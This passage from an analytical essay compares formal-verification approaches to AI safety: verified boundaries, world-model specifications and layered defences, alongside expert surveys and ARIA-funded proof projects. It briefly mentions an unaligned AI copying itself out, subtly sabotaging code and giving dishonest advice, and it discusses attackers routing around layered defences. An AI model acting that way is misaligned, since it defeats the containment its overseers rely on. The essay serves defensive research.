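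The picture of slices fits only defences that cover the same harm. If two independent defences each miss 10% of attacks of the same kind, together they miss only 1%. But a boundary proof and a truthfulness test cover different harms, so neither makes up for the other's gaps. In the calculation above, improving one leaves the other's term unchanged. Even defences that cover the same harm aren't independent when an attacker can search for a route through all of them.

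### Closing the gap to the world

Omohundro would not leave permitted channels to other methods. According to Dougherty, he would rather close the world-spec gap than settle for many imperfect layers. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a writer who is evidently Omohundro says that he and Tegmark want people to design systems so that their safety can be formally verified.

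The calculation supports his ambition. If permitted channels carry 4% of the risk, somebody has to reduce that figure, and a specification about consequences could do so as rigorously as a proof about a boundary. The following-distance example shows that this can work when a few equations describe the harm. The approach depends on a good enough world model, which is the point where the dispute over DNA synthesis ended. Partial success would still be useful, since each harm that engineers learn to specify makes c smaller.

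Failure would also be worse under Omohundro's approach than under Dougherty's. Dougherty's plan assumes that if one layer in his stack has a hole, other layers exist. A government that believed it had closed the world-spec gap might remove those layers, leaving none to guard against an error in the world model. Omohundro's supporters could keep Dougherty's precautions while pursuing Omohundro's aim.

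### Verified software and safety research

Hatfield-Dodds, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, says he likes formal verification and values a portfolio of methods. He objects to papers that claim too much. He broadly favours using AI to write verified tools and software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

His main reason is that conventional software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Where it does match, people should use the software. He expects companies to keep using learned models for the remaining tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those models. This is a strong objection to Tegmark's plan to deploy extracted code in place of networks. It is a weaker objection to a verified boundary, which leaves the learned model in place and restricts what it can do.

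His conclusion still holds given that distinction. A boundary can't make a model's advice honest or its code free of subtle sabotage, so the 4% in the calculation is work for people who study models. Dougherty could accept this without changing his programme. The two differ mainly in emphasis, because Dougherty wants more people to work on a neglected layer and Hatfield-Dodds wants nobody to mistake that layer for the whole defence. They disagree more deeply with Omohundro about whether proof can ever cover the danger that containment doesn't.

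### What specialists think

Two groups of researchers have asked specialists what AI security work matters most. Their results show how much specialists value verified boundaries and how hard they think these are to build, but neither group asked what share of the danger crosses a boundary.

*Expert Survey* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked 53 specialists to rate subsets of a list of 105 research areas on importance and tractability. Multiplying the two ratings gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Research on interactions between several agents consistently ranked highly. Eight areas were rated high in importance but low in tractability, because the specialists doubted that $10 million and two years would achieve much. Some of the eight concern understanding what goes on inside models. The others are the applied security engineering needed to build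 a strong boundary, including access control and protection of the keys that unlock a model's weights.

Gekker and colleagues' agenda, published in July 2026, gives a more direct rating. They interviewed five experts, then held a workshop for 14 people from industry, government and civil society, where participants rated the importance of 68 projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the wording of the scale, and averaged them. "Provable security assurances" against specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying itself out, scored 35.20, ranking tenth, or ninth after the researchers merged two projects on sharing information. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first with 46.89, and permission frameworks for agents scored 46.00.

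The exact rank means little. Participants could skip projects, and ten raters would produce a score of 35.20 if three gave a 5, five gave a 4 and two gave a 3. In that case, one rater changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the score to 44.2 and the rank to fourth, while one changing a 5 to a 4 would have dropped the project out of the top ten. A safer conclusion is that most participants thought provable containment was important and few thought it was the most important thing to do.

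Seven other experts estimated the effort that each project would take. The researchers then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Provable containment and permission frameworks each scored 0.03, against 1.27 for writing specifications for top-level red-team exercises. Calculating backwards from the scores gives a denominator about 80 times larger for provable containment than for the red-team specifications, because of the expected effort, the number of existing projects or both. The ranking therefore fits the earlier survey, in which specialists considered strong technical boundaries important but resource-intensive.

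Some of the people behind the agenda have a financial interest in it. One of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, and the disclosure statement says the recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market. RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the work. The larger limitation is that participants compared security projects only with one another, so a high score for containment doesn't mean that it covers more of the danger than research on honesty would.

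### If proofs become cheap

The estimates of effort may already be out of date. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions verified a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The degree of verification varied by layer. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other researchers would get the same result.

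ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, is testing whether such speed is possible on important software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), by its programme director, Nora Ammann, announced £20 million for teams that use AI to verify critical components. She argues that when security depends on finding and patching bugs, better AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof could remove a whole class of bugs at once. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks the output of each sprint.

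One of the funded projects, Keystone, concerns the software that runs language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that two customers' questions may share the same processor, so a failure of isolation could expose one customer's data to the other. The team wants machine-checked guarantees against this. Success would reduce b for a very large number of users but would not change how reliable their answers are.

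Specifications for real systems remain hard to get right even when proofs become easier to produce, as Kleppmann expected and Ammann agrees. AI systems can help to draft them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts that such help could allow verification of systems that would otherwise go unverified, but insists that people must be able to inspect the evidence independently of the AI system that produced it. A proof checker can check the proof, but a person has to read the specification and compare it with what the hospital needs. A finance manager could do that for a monthly limit on payments, but probably not for several thousand lines of rules about what an agent may do with patients' records.
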